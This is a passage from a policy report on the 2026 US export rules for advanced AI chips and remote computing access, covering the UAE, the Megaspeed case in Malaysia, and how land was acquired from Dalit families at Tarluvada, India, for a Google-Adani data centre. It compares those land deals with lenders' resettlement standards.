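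China is the main target, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries, including Russia, Iran, Cambodia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Zimbabwe. If a Zimbabwean company wanted to rent a large amount of computing power in South Africa, the provider would therefore fall under the same rule as if the customer were Chinese.

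The supplier must find out who the data centre's customers are, what know-your-customer checks the centre runs on them, and whether restricted persons directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, and the supplier must resolve the doubt before it ships anything.

The supplier needs to know what a data centre's customers are doing as well as who owns them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also applies when a permitted customer uses the data centre to train models for a restricted company, or to provide models to one. For example, if a Japanese software firm rents chips in Thailand and uses them to train a model for a client in Shanghai, the computing power counts as provided "for" the client.

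The rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centres", meaning separate sites that work as one by sharing resources and workloads over a network. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS would count the sites together.

Customers can also change after the chips arrive. An operator might install servers for a local bank and rent them to a restricted company two years later. Under the rule, this change of use counts as a transfer and needs permission, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. Suppliers that ship without a licence have to tell the recipient about this duty in writing. Investment screening has no real equivalent to this rule.

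Data centres that already provided computing power above the threshold to restricted companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Some press reports confused this deadline with the start of the whole rule. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, for example, reports that the rule takes effect 90 days after publication, but the law firms agree that it applied from the day of publication.

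The treatment of existing services is one of the weakest parts of the rule. WilmerHale's lawyers point out that the rule requires operators to get a licence without identifying the prohibition that the licence would lift. It also does not define "significant" computing power, though BIS apparently means the same 12,000,000 TPP. Computing power used only for recommender systems, the software that shops and social networks use to rank products or posts, is exempt if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. But Katten's lawyers noticed that the introduction to the rule gives operators serving such systems only 90 days before they too need a licence.

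BIS also announced a broad reading of an older rule, which requires exporters to have a licence to send advanced chips abroad "for" a restricted company. BIS now says the rule always covered data centres where such a company bought the chips or used more than half of the computing power. It advises suppliers that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's lawyers call the claims about past projects "contestable". If BIS is right, some deals that the parties thought were lawful when they signed them were violations.

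BIS decides applications under the new customer test case by case. Companies will do much of the everyday checking, and lenders may do some of it. Katten's lawyers suggest that lenders add export controls to their checks on borrowers and treat a breach as a possible default, so a project company that has never dealt with BIS may first learn of the rule from a loan agreement. They also advise operators to write audit and termination rights into customer contracts.

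### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

For an ordinary AI chip, TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022 and still used in many data centres, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP for one H100

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A data centre therefore crosses the threshold when it lets restricted companies use about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. For a newer chip with two and a half times the H100's performance, the number would be about 300. Since the threshold is fixed in TPP, the number of chips it allows will fall as chips improve.

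If an H100 with its share of the server, network and cooling needs 1.4 kilowatts, a 100 MW data centre can run about 71,000 of them, and 760 chips are roughly 1 per cent of that. The share is 0.8 per cent at 1 kilowatt per chip and 1.5 per cent at 2 kilowatts. The operator of a large campus could therefore need a licence because of one customer that uses about 1 per cent of its capacity.

Those 760 chips would draw only about 1 MW, well below the German and Dutch thresholds for screening a foreign purchase. But those thresholds apply to the whole site, while the American one counts only what restricted companies use, so a 100 MW campus without such customers can fall outside the new customer test.

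WilmerHale's lawyers call the threshold notably low. The Diffusion Rule let a buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, about 1,700 H100s and more than twice the new figure. The comparison is imperfect because the old allowance applied to chips shipped to a buyer in a year, while the new threshold applies to computing power that certain users can access. It is also unclear whether an operator with several small Chinese customers must add their computing power together. WilmerHale's lawyers describe one total for all restricted customers at a data centre or group of linked centres, whereas Katten's advise operators to track computing power for each customer group.

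The low threshold looks odd beside American policy on sales to China. Pillsbury (2026), another law firm, reports that since January 2026 BIS has considered licences case by case for buyers in China seeking chips below 21,000 TPP, including Nvidia's H200. Direct sales of more powerful chips still face a presumption of refusal. A Chinese company may therefore be able to buy H200s under licence for use at home, while a foreign data centre operator needs a separate licence to rent it a similar amount of computing power.

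### Licences by destination, and the exception for American companies

The customer test applies worldwide. Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips' use. BIS considers these countries to have a higher than normal risk of diversion, in which chips end up with someone who is not allowed to have them. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

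Companies headquartered in the United States, and their subsidiaries, are exempt from this second requirement. Instead, their suppliers must send BIS a monthly report listing the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS therefore learns who received the chips but cannot refuse the delivery beforehand.

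Under this rule, Kita Models, the hypothetical Japanese developer that wanted 200 MW, would need licences for its chips if it built its campus in Malaysia, while an American developer building there would not. If Kita instead rented computing time from an American cloud company, the cloud company would be the recipient of the chips and Kita would not have to apply for a licence. The cloud company would still have to ask whether Kita trains models for restricted companies.

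| Recipient of advanced AI chips | Licence because of the destination? | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian or Japanese company in Malaysia | Yes | BIS decides case by case |
| American cloud company in Malaysia | No | Monthly reports by the supplier |
| Emirati government agency in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | No | State-owned companies not included |
| G42 in the UAE | No | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 |
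| Unlisted Emirati company in the UAE | Yes | Can apply to join the approved list |
| French company in France | No | None |

In every row, a licence may still be necessary because of the customers the data centre serves.

The exemption affects competition inside the host country. The Straits Times describes a two-tier market in Singapore, with strict licensing for local operators and easier access for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Singapore government responded that it was studying the rule and talking to US authorities about "trusted access" for Singapore companies. The Emirati government has already obtained a similar arrangement.

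### The United Arab Emirates and the terms for G42

BIS relaxed its rules for the UAE in July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the country into a group of close partners but kept the licence requirement for advanced AI chips, with exceptions for named recipients. The exceptions cover Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, and these American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

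The only commercial Emirati companies with this approval at the time were G42, the Abu Dhabi technology group behind Stargate UAE, and its subsidiary Core42, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. If they have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they have to apply again to keep it. The rule doesn't specify how a group with its headquarters in Abu Dhabi could qualify as a U.S. company, although doing so could greatly change who controls it.

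G42's published entry gives the company's name and its authorisation. It does not require G42 to guard the chips, allow inspections, report on customers or invest a set sum in the United States. BIS discusses security and investment only in its general reasons, where it describes the UAE as a regional leader in export controls, notes that BIS has an enforcement officer there, and values Emirati investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion. The rule also refers to an agreement on AI that the two governments concluded in May 2025. Any further undertakings by G42 are in documents that the rule does not reproduce, so outsiders cannot check whether the company is keeping them.

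Approval to receive chips without a licence does not remove licence requirements that depend on how the chips are used, including the new customer test. If G42 gave restricted companies more than 12,000,000 TPP, its place on the list would not exempt it from these requirements.

Other Emirati companies can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. BIS considers American security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's ability to comply with the rules and its past record. It has also said it intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

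Lawyers differ on what the November rule changed for the UAE. Holland & Knight's summary includes a new licence requirement for the country, with an exception for transactions that involve only approved recipients, while other firms' summaries name only the five countries. The wording of the July rule may explain the difference. Lawyers at Akin noticed that it changed the binding text only for a less powerful class of chips. For the most powerful class, the exemption appeared only in the introduction, where BIS explained how it would enforce the rules. If the November rule put this arrangement into the binding text, it did more to confirm it than to tighten it.

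Of the companies involved in Stargate UAE, OpenAI, Oracle and G42 are on the list, while Khazna, Cisco and SoftBank are not. This does not necessarily block the project, because only the ultimate recipient of the chips and the end users need approval. However, each of these companies can bring in its own customers, and the requirement that "all end users" be approved matters more as the number of customers grows.

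### Megaspeed and Speedmatrix in Malaysia

The case of Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, did the most to bring about the November rule. Megaspeed has bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres in South-East Asia, including Malaysia, and sells computing power to Chinese companies. *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026), a Business Times article, cites filings with the Companies Commission of Malaysia showing that Megaspeed is the parent company of Speedmatrix, which is registered in Malaysia.

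US authorities suspect that Megaspeed diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China, which would break US export law. The New York Times also reported that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology group Alibaba at a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor owned by the conglomerate YTL. The Straits Times reports that providing computing power remotely in this way was not illegal before the November rule. Under BIS's broad reading of the older rule, however, such past projects could have been illegal if Alibaba bought the chips or used more than half of the computing power.

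Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments about Megaspeed. According to the statement, Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, the departments said, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents carried out on-site checks with Singapore police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments promised to act on "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

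Singapore's government confirmed that it had investigated possible false declarations about the destination of servers. The servers had gone through Singapore to Malaysia and might then have gone elsewhere. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry has complained that US authorities gave its investigators little help despite repeated requests. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was investigating whether companies' re-exports of chips complied with Malaysian law. It said it welcomed data-centre investment but would not let others use the country to get around export controls.

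After the November rule came out, BIS added seven companies to its Entity List, the US trade blacklist. Megaspeed and Speedmatrix are both on it. The Malaysian Investment Development Authority then said it would advise all of Malaysia's data-centre operators not to host the listed companies, lease them space or provide them with services. The trade ministry also corrected reports that had included PT Megaspeed International among the companies listed under Malaysia. Two of the seven, Speedmatrix and MSFusion, are listed there, but PT Megaspeed International is an Indonesian subsidiary that neither runs nor rents a data centre in Malaysia.

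The public record therefore shows who owned Speedmatrix, that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, that several governments opened investigations and that BIS blacklisted the companies, but it does not establish that chips went to China. The authorities conducting the investigation, not Megaspeed, provided the account of it, and blacklisting is an administrative decision that does not require a criminal conviction.

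The timing reflects badly on the licensing system. About 17 months passed between the on-site checks and the listing, and during that time other suppliers and Malaysian landlords had no blacklist entry to alert them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly said that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid upsetting relations with China. If so, Commerce delayed the decision for diplomatic reasons unrelated to the evidence. One possible defence is that an earlier listing might have alerted the people under investigation, but the listing came only after the case had become a public controversy.

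The Malaysian authorities could see part of the arrangement. The company register listed the parent of Speedmatrix, and the trade ministry had made verification visits, which it described as routine monitoring, to data centres that the firm occupied. But a shareholder register does not record customers, and an inspector cannot tell by counting servers who is using them from abroad. American officials wanted that information, and no one in Malaysia had been required to collect it for them.

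### Is the rule an overreach?

China's foreign ministry called the November rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that the United States was applying its law in other countries. The complaint has some basis, because a Malaysian operator renting Malaysian floor space to a Chinese customer may now need US permission, even though the contract breaks no Malaysian law and no chip moves.

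American lawyers have raised a related objection to the rule's legal basis. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its rules, because the provider does not send the user any goods, software or technology. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring such services under export control, which passed the House of Representatives but has not become law. WilmerHale's lawyers ask whether BIS can now do by regulation what it apparently thought required a new statute.

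The reply is that the United States is still controlling American hardware. BIS presents a change in a data centre's customers as a transfer of the chips inside the country, and such transfers have long needed permission. Operators that reject American conditions can buy other chips, although few are as good. This argument is stronger for new deliveries, where the buyer knows the terms, than for existing services, whose operators bought their chips before the new customer test existed.

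Supporters also argue that the ban on direct sales means little if Chinese companies can rent the same chips in neighbouring countries. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports these figures from Nikkei Asia. Supporters of tighter controls have reason to use the higher projections, but even half as much remote access would be a serious gap in the policy.

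However, the rule is inconsistent with this aim. Chinese companies can still lease data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. Analysts told the newspaper that the government had rushed the measures, and pointed to drafting errors. The best justification for treating the same customer as a danger in Singapore but acceptable in the United States is probably that the American government can inspect and shut down a data centre on its own territory.

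Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expects the rule to reduce demand for AI computing in existing and planned data centres in Southeast Asia, especially in Malaysia (박, 2026, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*). Lim Siew Khee, an analyst at the broker CGS International, expects slower AI investment into 2027 while companies wait to learn how licensing will work. She thinks demand from local businesses and governments will sustain data-centre investment more broadly.

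### What an export licence leaves out

When BIS considers a licence for one of the five countries, it looks at the effect on American security and foreign policy, how well the country enforces its own export controls, and how closely it works with BIS. The criteria do not cover how the operator obtained the land, what the project will do to electricity bills, or whether an official took a bribe. They also leave out conflicts of interest on the American side, such as those critics see in an Emirati stake in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company.

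BIS also chooses which countries to restrict by the risk of diversion, not the weakness of local regulation. Kenya has no general security screening of foreign investors, but it is in none of the country groups for which BIS requires a licence by destination. A developer without restricted customers could fill a campus there with advanced chips without applying for a licence. The size of a project and its effect on the people around it do not change whether it needs one. In Malaysia, an American hyperscaler could equip a 1 GW campus without a licence, while a local hospital would normally need one for a few of the same chips.

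Narrow investment screening is usually defended on the grounds that other laws deal with other harms. The same defence applies to export licensing, and export officials have a further reason to limit their reviews to chips. If Washington made licences depend on local land or labour conditions, the charge of overreach would be much harder to answer. A host government might also object that the same official could then both approve its land policy and promote American exports.

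A minister may present an American licence, like clearance by a screening office, as general approval of a project. The host may not learn what the checks found, because the monthly reports on American buyers go to BIS. Suppliers and operators already have the information about customers, and a host government could require copies from them. Malaysia is well placed to do so because it is considering its own law on data-centre operations and the use of advanced chips.

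## How land is obtained and whose rights are checked

Whether the people on the land agreed to leave, and what they received for it, depends mostly on the host state's land law and on how the developer obtained the site. A government that wants the project can often choose the route with the fewest safeguards. Export licensing and investment screening do not deal with either question.

### Routes to a site

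| Route | Who must agree | Who receives money | Who tends to be left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase from owners | Every owner with a title | The owners, at a negotiated price | Tenants, labourers, relatives who share the land by custom |
| Lease or sale of state land | The ministry or agency that holds it | The agency or the treasury | People who farm or graze it without papers |
| Compulsory acquisition | Nobody, unless the law sets a consent share | Owners, and other users if the law recognises them | Anyone missing from the land records |
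| Plot in an industrial zone | The zone authority | The authority | Earlier holders, who have no say over the later buyer |
| Land pooling | Owners who join the scheme | Owners, in smaller plots with roads and services | Tenants and labourers |

Of the ways to obtain land, purchase gives people with a title the most power, because any of them can refuse to sell. A buyer therefore has reason to hide the size of its project and who is behind it. Indumugi C, a lawyer interviewed for *‘Distributing Land Like Candy’* by the Indian news site BehanBox, worries that companies are acquiring land in India without local people knowing that it is for data centres. A farmer who thinks the buyer wants to grow mangoes will ask for a much lower price than one who knows a data centre is planned.

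When the state holds the land, the important decision is whether an official records it as vacant. Families may have used the land for generations without a document, and once the official records it as vacant, they have no part in the negotiation. That makes the decision an obvious target for bribery.

Governments can acquire land compulsorily only for a public purpose, and they usually set the price by a formula. Owners can contest the price more easily than the acquisition. Several Indian states now class data centres as essential services or public-purpose infrastructure, the same legal category as schools and hospitals.

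In an industrial zone, a public corporation assembles the land and then allots plots to companies. The Andhra Pradesh Industrial Infrastructure Corporation (APIIC) does this in the state where Google is building. A company that buys from such a corporation can truthfully say it bought from the government, because the corporation had already dealt with the farmers.

Land pooling compensates owners with land instead of cash. For the new state capital at Amaravati, Andhra Pradesh asked landowners to give up their fields and promised them developed plots in return. BehanBox reports that tenant farmers, who had worked some of those fields without formal title, got nothing from the exchange.

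### What India's act of 2013 requires

India's land acquisition law is strong on paper. The Right to Fair Compensation and Transparency in Land Acquisition, Rehabilitation and Resettlement Act of 2013 replaced a colonial statute of 1894 that let officials take land with little scrutiny. Under the new act, the process starts with a social impact assessment, which includes a public hearing and examines who lives on or from the land and what they would lose. An independent group of experts then reviews the assessment and can recommend dropping the project.

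If the land is for a private company, 80 per cent of the affected families who own land or have been assigned it by the state must consent. The threshold is 70 per cent for a partnership between government and a company, and the government needs no consent for its own projects. Tenants, sharecroppers and farm labourers have no vote, but the act counts them as affected families for resettlement help if they have depended on the land for three years.

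The payment for rural land follows a formula:

compensation = market value × rural factor (between 1 and 2) × 2

The final doubling is a "solatium", meant to compensate owners for being forced to sell. Rural owners can therefore receive up to four times the market value. Officials value trees and buildings separately. They derive the market value from registered prices, which Indian buyers and sellers often understate to save tax, so the multiple may be applied to too low a figure. The act also forbids the state to take possession before it has paid or offered the compensation in full.

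Indian states are largely responsible for land, and they can amend the act with the President's assent. The central government tried to write broad exemptions into the act by ordinance in 2014 and gave up the following year. Several states then passed their own exemptions. Andhra Pradesh exempted rural infrastructure and industrial corridors, among other things, from both the assessment and the consent requirement. BehanBox also found that the act's checks do not apply when a state industrial corporation passes on land it already holds in its "land bank". Researchers told the site they knew of no documented social impact assessment for any data centre proposed or under construction in India.

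### The land at Tarluvada

Google's planned campus of about 1 GW near Visakhapatnam uses three sites. According to Business Standard's *Andhra govt boosts land allotment for Google AI data centers*, a state order of 18 February 2026 raised the total from 480 to 601.4 acres, with 266.6 acres at the village of Tarluvada, 160 at Adavivaram and Mudasarlova, and 175 at Rambilli. Google's Indian subsidiary, Raiden Infotech, asked the state to allot all the land to Adani Infra, part of the Indian conglomerate Adani, so none of the allotments are in Google's name. Adani Infra was setting up a separate project company for each site.

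Tarluvada is the largest site and has the most disputed land. In the 1970s the state gave two acres each to some 50 landless families there. They were Dalits, the communities at the bottom of the caste order, who for generations could not own land. Relli Ramakrishna, whose family received land, describes in BehanBox's *The Data Center Has Taken Everything* how the recipients spent nearly ten years clearing rocks and thickets before they could plant cashew and mango trees. The families hold "D-pattas", documents for land that the state has assigned to them on conditions. A 1977 act bans the transfer of such land to stop richer people from buying it up. The ban protected the families from moneylenders but left the state as their only possible buyer.

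Published figures for the land that Dalit families lost range from about 110 acres to 204. *Tarluvada IT Hub* (2026), an opinion article critical of the project, gives both figures but could not confirm either. Most of the difference seems to come from whether land held without papers is counted. Residents told Deccan Chronicle (*Google Picks Turlawada in Vizag for 308.65-acre Data Centre*) that the area the state wanted in Tarluvada comprised 110.67 acres of D-patta land, 88 acres that people occupied without papers, 7 unclaimed acres and 101 vacant ones. Without the vacant land, this comes to about 206 acres, close to the 204 that the monitoring group Land Conflict Watch gives for D-patta and unrecorded land together. Arab News' *Local fears mount as construction begins on Google's India AI hub* (2026) reports that about 200 acres belonged to Dalit families. That would be correct only if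 the people without papers were also Dalits, which the residents' figures do not show.

Payment depended heavily on the category. The state first offered a base rate of Rs 17 lakh an acre (a lakh is 100,000 rupees) and raised it to Rs 20 lakh after farmers objected. Deccan Chronicle's *AP Government Starts Paying Farmers Providing Land for Google Data Centre* reports that the base rate for occupiers not listed in the official records was half as much, rising from Rs 8.5 lakh to Rs 10 lakh. Holders of D-pattas reportedly got two and a half times the base rate, which matches the formula in the 2013 act if the rural factor is 1.25.

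20 lakh × 1.25 × 2 = 50 lakh an acre

The state later cut the cash to Rs 40 lakh an acre and promised 20 cents of land, a fifth of an acre, for each acre it took. Pyla Kondamma, a farmer and former head of the village council, told BehanBox that the villagers had asked for this because money divided among five or six children would not buy any of them a field. The package also included a contract job for each household and a shop in a planned complex. The New Indian Express' *'Struggling with water scarcity'* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, says Chandala Sadamma received more than $82,000 for two acres, which fits Rs 40 lakh an acre. But UA.News' *Google and Adani build $15bn AI hub in India*, relaying the Canadian broadcaster CBC, says another farmer sold an acre for Rs 17 lakh. He may have been quoting the first base rate, or he may have been paid far less than his neighbours.

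### Was the price fair?

E.A.S. Sarma, a former head of India's power ministry who now campaigns against the project, told Arab News that farmers received less than a fifth of the market value. Two other prices allow a rough check of his claim. Peri (2026) reports in *Andhra Pradesh government allots 91 acres for logistics park* that the state allotted land in the same sub-district for Rs 55 lakh an acre. The village head said brokers had been offering farmers Rs 1.15 crore (115 lakh).

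| Price of an acre nearby | Cash of Rs 40 lakh covers | Cash plus the promised 0.2 acre covers |
|---|---|---|
| Rs 55 lakh (state's price for a logistics park) | 73 per cent | 93 per cent |
| Rs 115 lakh (brokers' reported offer) | 35 per cent | 55 per cent |

Neither price supports "less than a fifth" when compared with what D-patta holders say they were promised. Sarma's figure holds if he compared the base rate of Rs 20 lakh with the brokers' offer. Both comparisons have problems, because a state may subsidise land for industry, and the local member of the state assembly accused the middlemen of misleading farmers with false promises. Brokers may have been betting on the price the land would fetch once Google arrived.

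Kondamma said she earned about Rs 80,000 an acre each year from farming after expenses, so the Rs 40 lakh payment equals fifty years of income from one acre. Some families have built houses with the money. But a family that wanted to keep farming nearby could not replace its land with the cash alone, and the two women said the promised land, jobs and shops had not arrived almost eight months after they gave up their fields.

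Part of the cash was also missing. Kondamma says that her family farmed two acres, that its document recorded 1.8, and that the new survey reduced this to 1.6. Ramakrishna's family gave up four acres and says it has received money for two. Officials told her there was a discrepancy in the numbers. If the 2013 act's rule on possession had governed these transfers, the state should have resolved the discrepancy before letting the bulldozers in.

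### Consent or pressure

Officials say that 51 holders of assigned land consented in writing. When payments began, the assembly member said that more than 60 per cent of farmers had handed in consent documents, which would have been too few under the 2013 act for a private project or a partnership. The number grew, and the village head later told Deccan Chronicle, in *Land acquisition for Google picks up in Tarluwada*, that all but four or five farmers were willing. The Federal's *Why a nondescript village in Andhra is pinning its hopes* reports that Bali Venkatrao, a former deputy head of the village council who gave up 4.08 acres of D-patta land, said he was satisfied with the terms. It also mentions a group of Dalit farmers who had been protesting for three months.

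Kondamma and Ramakrishna allege that officials obtained the land by deception. For decades, their families had asked for corrections to survey numbers that did not match their plots. In mid-2025, revenue officials offered to survey the land and issue correct documents, and assured the families that the land would remain theirs. According to Ramakrishna, the officials used the survey to work out the compensation and only afterwards told the families that a company was coming. The villagers learned from neighbours that it was Google. She says officials then warned that the land belonged to the government and that anyone who refused would lose the land and the compensation. By her account, 15 of the 50 families gave in early and the others followed.

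No court has tested these allegations, and the officials she accuses have not publicly answered them in detail. The allegations don't necessarily contradict the written consents, because a family that believes the state will take its field anyway has a good reason to sign. The signature on file would be the same whether or not the family signed willingly.

If an official did give that warning, it was probably wrong in law. In 2004 a larger bench of the Andhra Pradesh High Court decided in Mekala Pandu that when the state takes back assigned land for a public purpose, it must compensate the holder on the same basis as a full owner. The News Minute reported that the state cabinet later gave Dalit holders full rights over assigned land after 20 years. The Tarluvada families had held theirs for about 50. If that change covered them, they were owners, and the state needed either a voluntary sale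 or a proper acquisition.

### The state, the companies and the courts

Oman Observer's *Google’s $15 billion India data centre project battles water, wildlife concerns* reports that the state government, in a statement to Reuters, called activists' concerns about the project "incorrect and misleading" but promised redress for any legitimate claim. The government told AFP that people who had lived on the site were getting new housing as well as money. Alexander Smith, who runs infrastructure and energy for Google in the Asia-Pacific region, told AFP that the investment carried "an obligation to be a good neighbour".

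Google has said little about the land itself. It did not answer Rest of World magazine's questions about the farmers, according to the magazine's article, which Scroll republished. Business and Human Rights Center's *India* reports that Google and Adani also did not respond when a non-profit that tracks companies' conduct asked them to. Deccan Herald reported that the state has refused to release its memorandum of understanding with Google, so outsiders cannot check what the two agreed about the farmers.

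The best-known court case concerns a different site, 160 acres at Adavivaram that belong to the Simhachalam temple. Bolisetty Satyanarayana, an environmental activist, petitioned the Andhra Pradesh High Court, arguing that the authorities had no right to hand over temple land for commercial use without the court's permission and that they never properly studied the effect on a nearby reservoir and wildlife sanctuary. The state replied that the temple had only leased the land to APIIC, for about Rs 26 crore (260 million rupees) a year, according to Mint's *HC asks Andhra govt to check if Google-Adani data centre has legal*. In August 2026 the judges declined to freeze the project.

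On 6 October the court let work continue at the developer's "own risk and cost". Mint's *Work on Google-Adani data centre can continue at developer's own risk* explains that the project company cannot later cite the money it has spent as a reason for the court to spare the project. At that hearing, the state's Advocate General said the government had examined every aspect before giving permission, and the developer's lawyer said a building clearance was enough for a data centre (ETV Bharat 2026, in Telugu). The case is still open.

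V.S. Krishna of the Human Rights Forum, a local campaign group, has challenged the environmental clearances for Tarluvada and Rambilli before the National Green Tribunal, a court for environmental disputes. The authorities had treated Tarluvada as an ordinary building project, which needs no public hearing, and cleared it in nine days. Neither case covers whether the Dalit families consented freely or received what officials promised. Families who want a ruling on that would need to bring their own case against the government, which still owes some of them money.

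A case in a neighbouring district may directly test the 2013 act. Forty-three farmers there have asked the High Court to cancel the allotment of 854.97 acres to Reliance Industries for an AI data centre. The New Indian Express' *Andhra Pradesh HC seeks government's response over land allotment* reports that they argue the state skipped the social impact assessment and the public consultation. They also say the land, which the government had described as barren, is irrigated and fertile and supports nearly 8,500 people.

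At Bidadi, near Bengaluru in the state of Karnataka, a land restriction harmed farmers before the state began acquiring their land for an "AI-powered city". Kava and Karunakaran reported in June 2026 that villagers had spent nearly two decades in a "red zone", imposed for a township that the state never built, where they could neither sell their land nor build on it. The restriction may also lower their compensation, because officials who look for recent sales to establish a market value will find few. A reviewer at Bidadi therefore has to look at events since the restriction began, rather than since 2025 as at Tarluvada.

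### Standards that come with a loan

Where national law is missing or the state has exempted a project from it, the most detailed rules come from lenders. The IFC, part of the World Bank Group, requires the companies it finances to follow its Performance Standards. The fifth, on land acquisition and resettlement, applies when a company gets land by expropriation, or by a negotiated sale in which the seller knows that the state can expropriate, but not when the owner is really free to refuse the sale. The standard would cover the Tarluvada sales as Kondamma and Ramakrishna describe them.

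Under this standard the company must pay replacement cost, which is the cost of buying equivalent land or assets, including fees. It must restore people's livelihoods to at least their earlier level and, where people lived from the land or held it collectively, offer them replacement land if feasible. It does not have to pay people for land they have no legal claim to, but it must pay them for what they built or planted there and help them re-establish themselves. If a government agency does the resettling, the company must compare the agency's plan with the standard and fill the gaps, so a developer could not simply rely on APIIC.

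The seventh standard gives indigenous peoples stronger protection. A company needs their free, prior and informed consent to move them from land they hold by tradition or custom. "Free" means without threats or bribes, "prior" means before the decision, and "informed" means that people know what the project is and how it will affect them. The IFC looks for an agreed negotiation process and evidence of an agreement, and it accepts that some members may still object. This standard probably would not cover Tarluvada. Dalits are a caste group, and the families there held individual plots that the state had given them, whereas the IFC's definition of indigenous peoples depends on features such as a collective attachment to ancestral land and a separate language or institutions.

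These standards bind a company by contract, and only while it needs the loan. Many commercial banks have adopted them through the Equator Principles, a voluntary agreement on large project loans. A data centre that borrows from such a bank may therefore have to comply even if the IFC is not involved, but a hyperscaler that pays from its own cash does not. In the Visakhapatnam deal, the state changed its sale agreements with the project companies on 20 August 2026 so that they could borrow from foreign lenders (The New Indian Express' *AP govt modifies sale agreements for land allotted to two Adani group*). A foreign bank that applies the Equator Principles could ask how the state obtained the land and refuse to release any money until the borrower settles unpaid claims.

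Governments have weaker duties. Under the 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, relocation should happen only with free, prior and informed consent, but the declaration is not a treaty, and Kenya abstained in the vote on it. In 2012 the UN Committee on World Food Security endorsed guidelines on land tenure, which governments had negotiated with help from the Food and Agriculture Organization. Under these guidelines, states should recognise legitimate customary rights even where the law does not yet protect them, and should consider capping the size of land deals or requiring parliamentary approval for those above a certain size. The guidelines are voluntary, but a reviewer can use them as a checklist and a legislature can turn them into law.

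### Olkaria IV

Olkaria IV, a geothermal power plant in Kenya's Rift Valley, is a documented example of lenders' rules in use. It is in the same steam field where Microsoft and G42 proposed their data centre, now stalled. The state-controlled electricity company KenGen built the plant with loans from the World Bank, the European Investment Bank (EIB) and others. To clear the area, KenGen moved more than a thousand people from four Maasai villages to a new settlement in 2014. Because the World Bank lent to the government, its own policies on resettlement and indigenous peoples applied instead of the IFC's. The two sets of policies were similar, though the World Bank's policy on indigenous peoples then required consultation leading to broad community support, not consent.

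In late 2014, some of the villagers complained to the World Bank's Inspection Panel, an independent body that examines whether the Bank has followed its own policies. They said that the new land was worse and further from their sources of income, that KenGen had left eligible people off its list, that they still had no title, and that consultation had been poor. In July 2015, the Panel reported that the new houses and public buildings were an improvement. But it also found that Bank staff had wrongly failed to apply the indigenous peoples policy to this community, that the consultation had made too little use of the Maa language and traditional elders, and that the Bank had done too little to ensure that people recovered their livelihoods.

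The Panel had no power to order compensation or stop the plant, which had been generating electricity since October 2014. It could only report to the Bank's board, which relied on management to draw up an action plan. The EIB's complaints office and the World Bank supported mediation between KenGen and the villagers. The two sides settled in 2016, with KenGen accepting further obligations on matters such as housing, roads and the title to the new land.

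The settlement was reached about two years after the move. Even so, unlike the Tarluvada families, the Maasai villagers could complain to an office that had to consider whether the resettlement met written standards, whatever title they held to the land. They could do so because their government had borrowed from a public bank. The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman takes similar complaints about private companies that borrow from the IFC. No equivalent office takes complaints about a campus that the developer funds itself.

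### The order of checks, and when it is too late

A land review has to begin before any official approaches a family. The reviewer needs the name of the final user, the names of all the project companies, and the total area, including later phases. If each site has its own company, a 600-acre project looks like three smaller ones. If the area grows after the first allotment, as Google's did by a quarter, it can include people whom nobody consulted.

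The reviewer should then list everyone who uses the land and what they grow there, and set a date after which newcomers cannot claim. This survey has to happen on the ground, with the land register as a second source. In Kondamma's case there were three different figures for the area of one farm. Surveyors should tell people what the survey is for. At Tarluvada, if the women's account is accurate, officials did the survey early but concealed the reason, which damaged trust in everything that followed.

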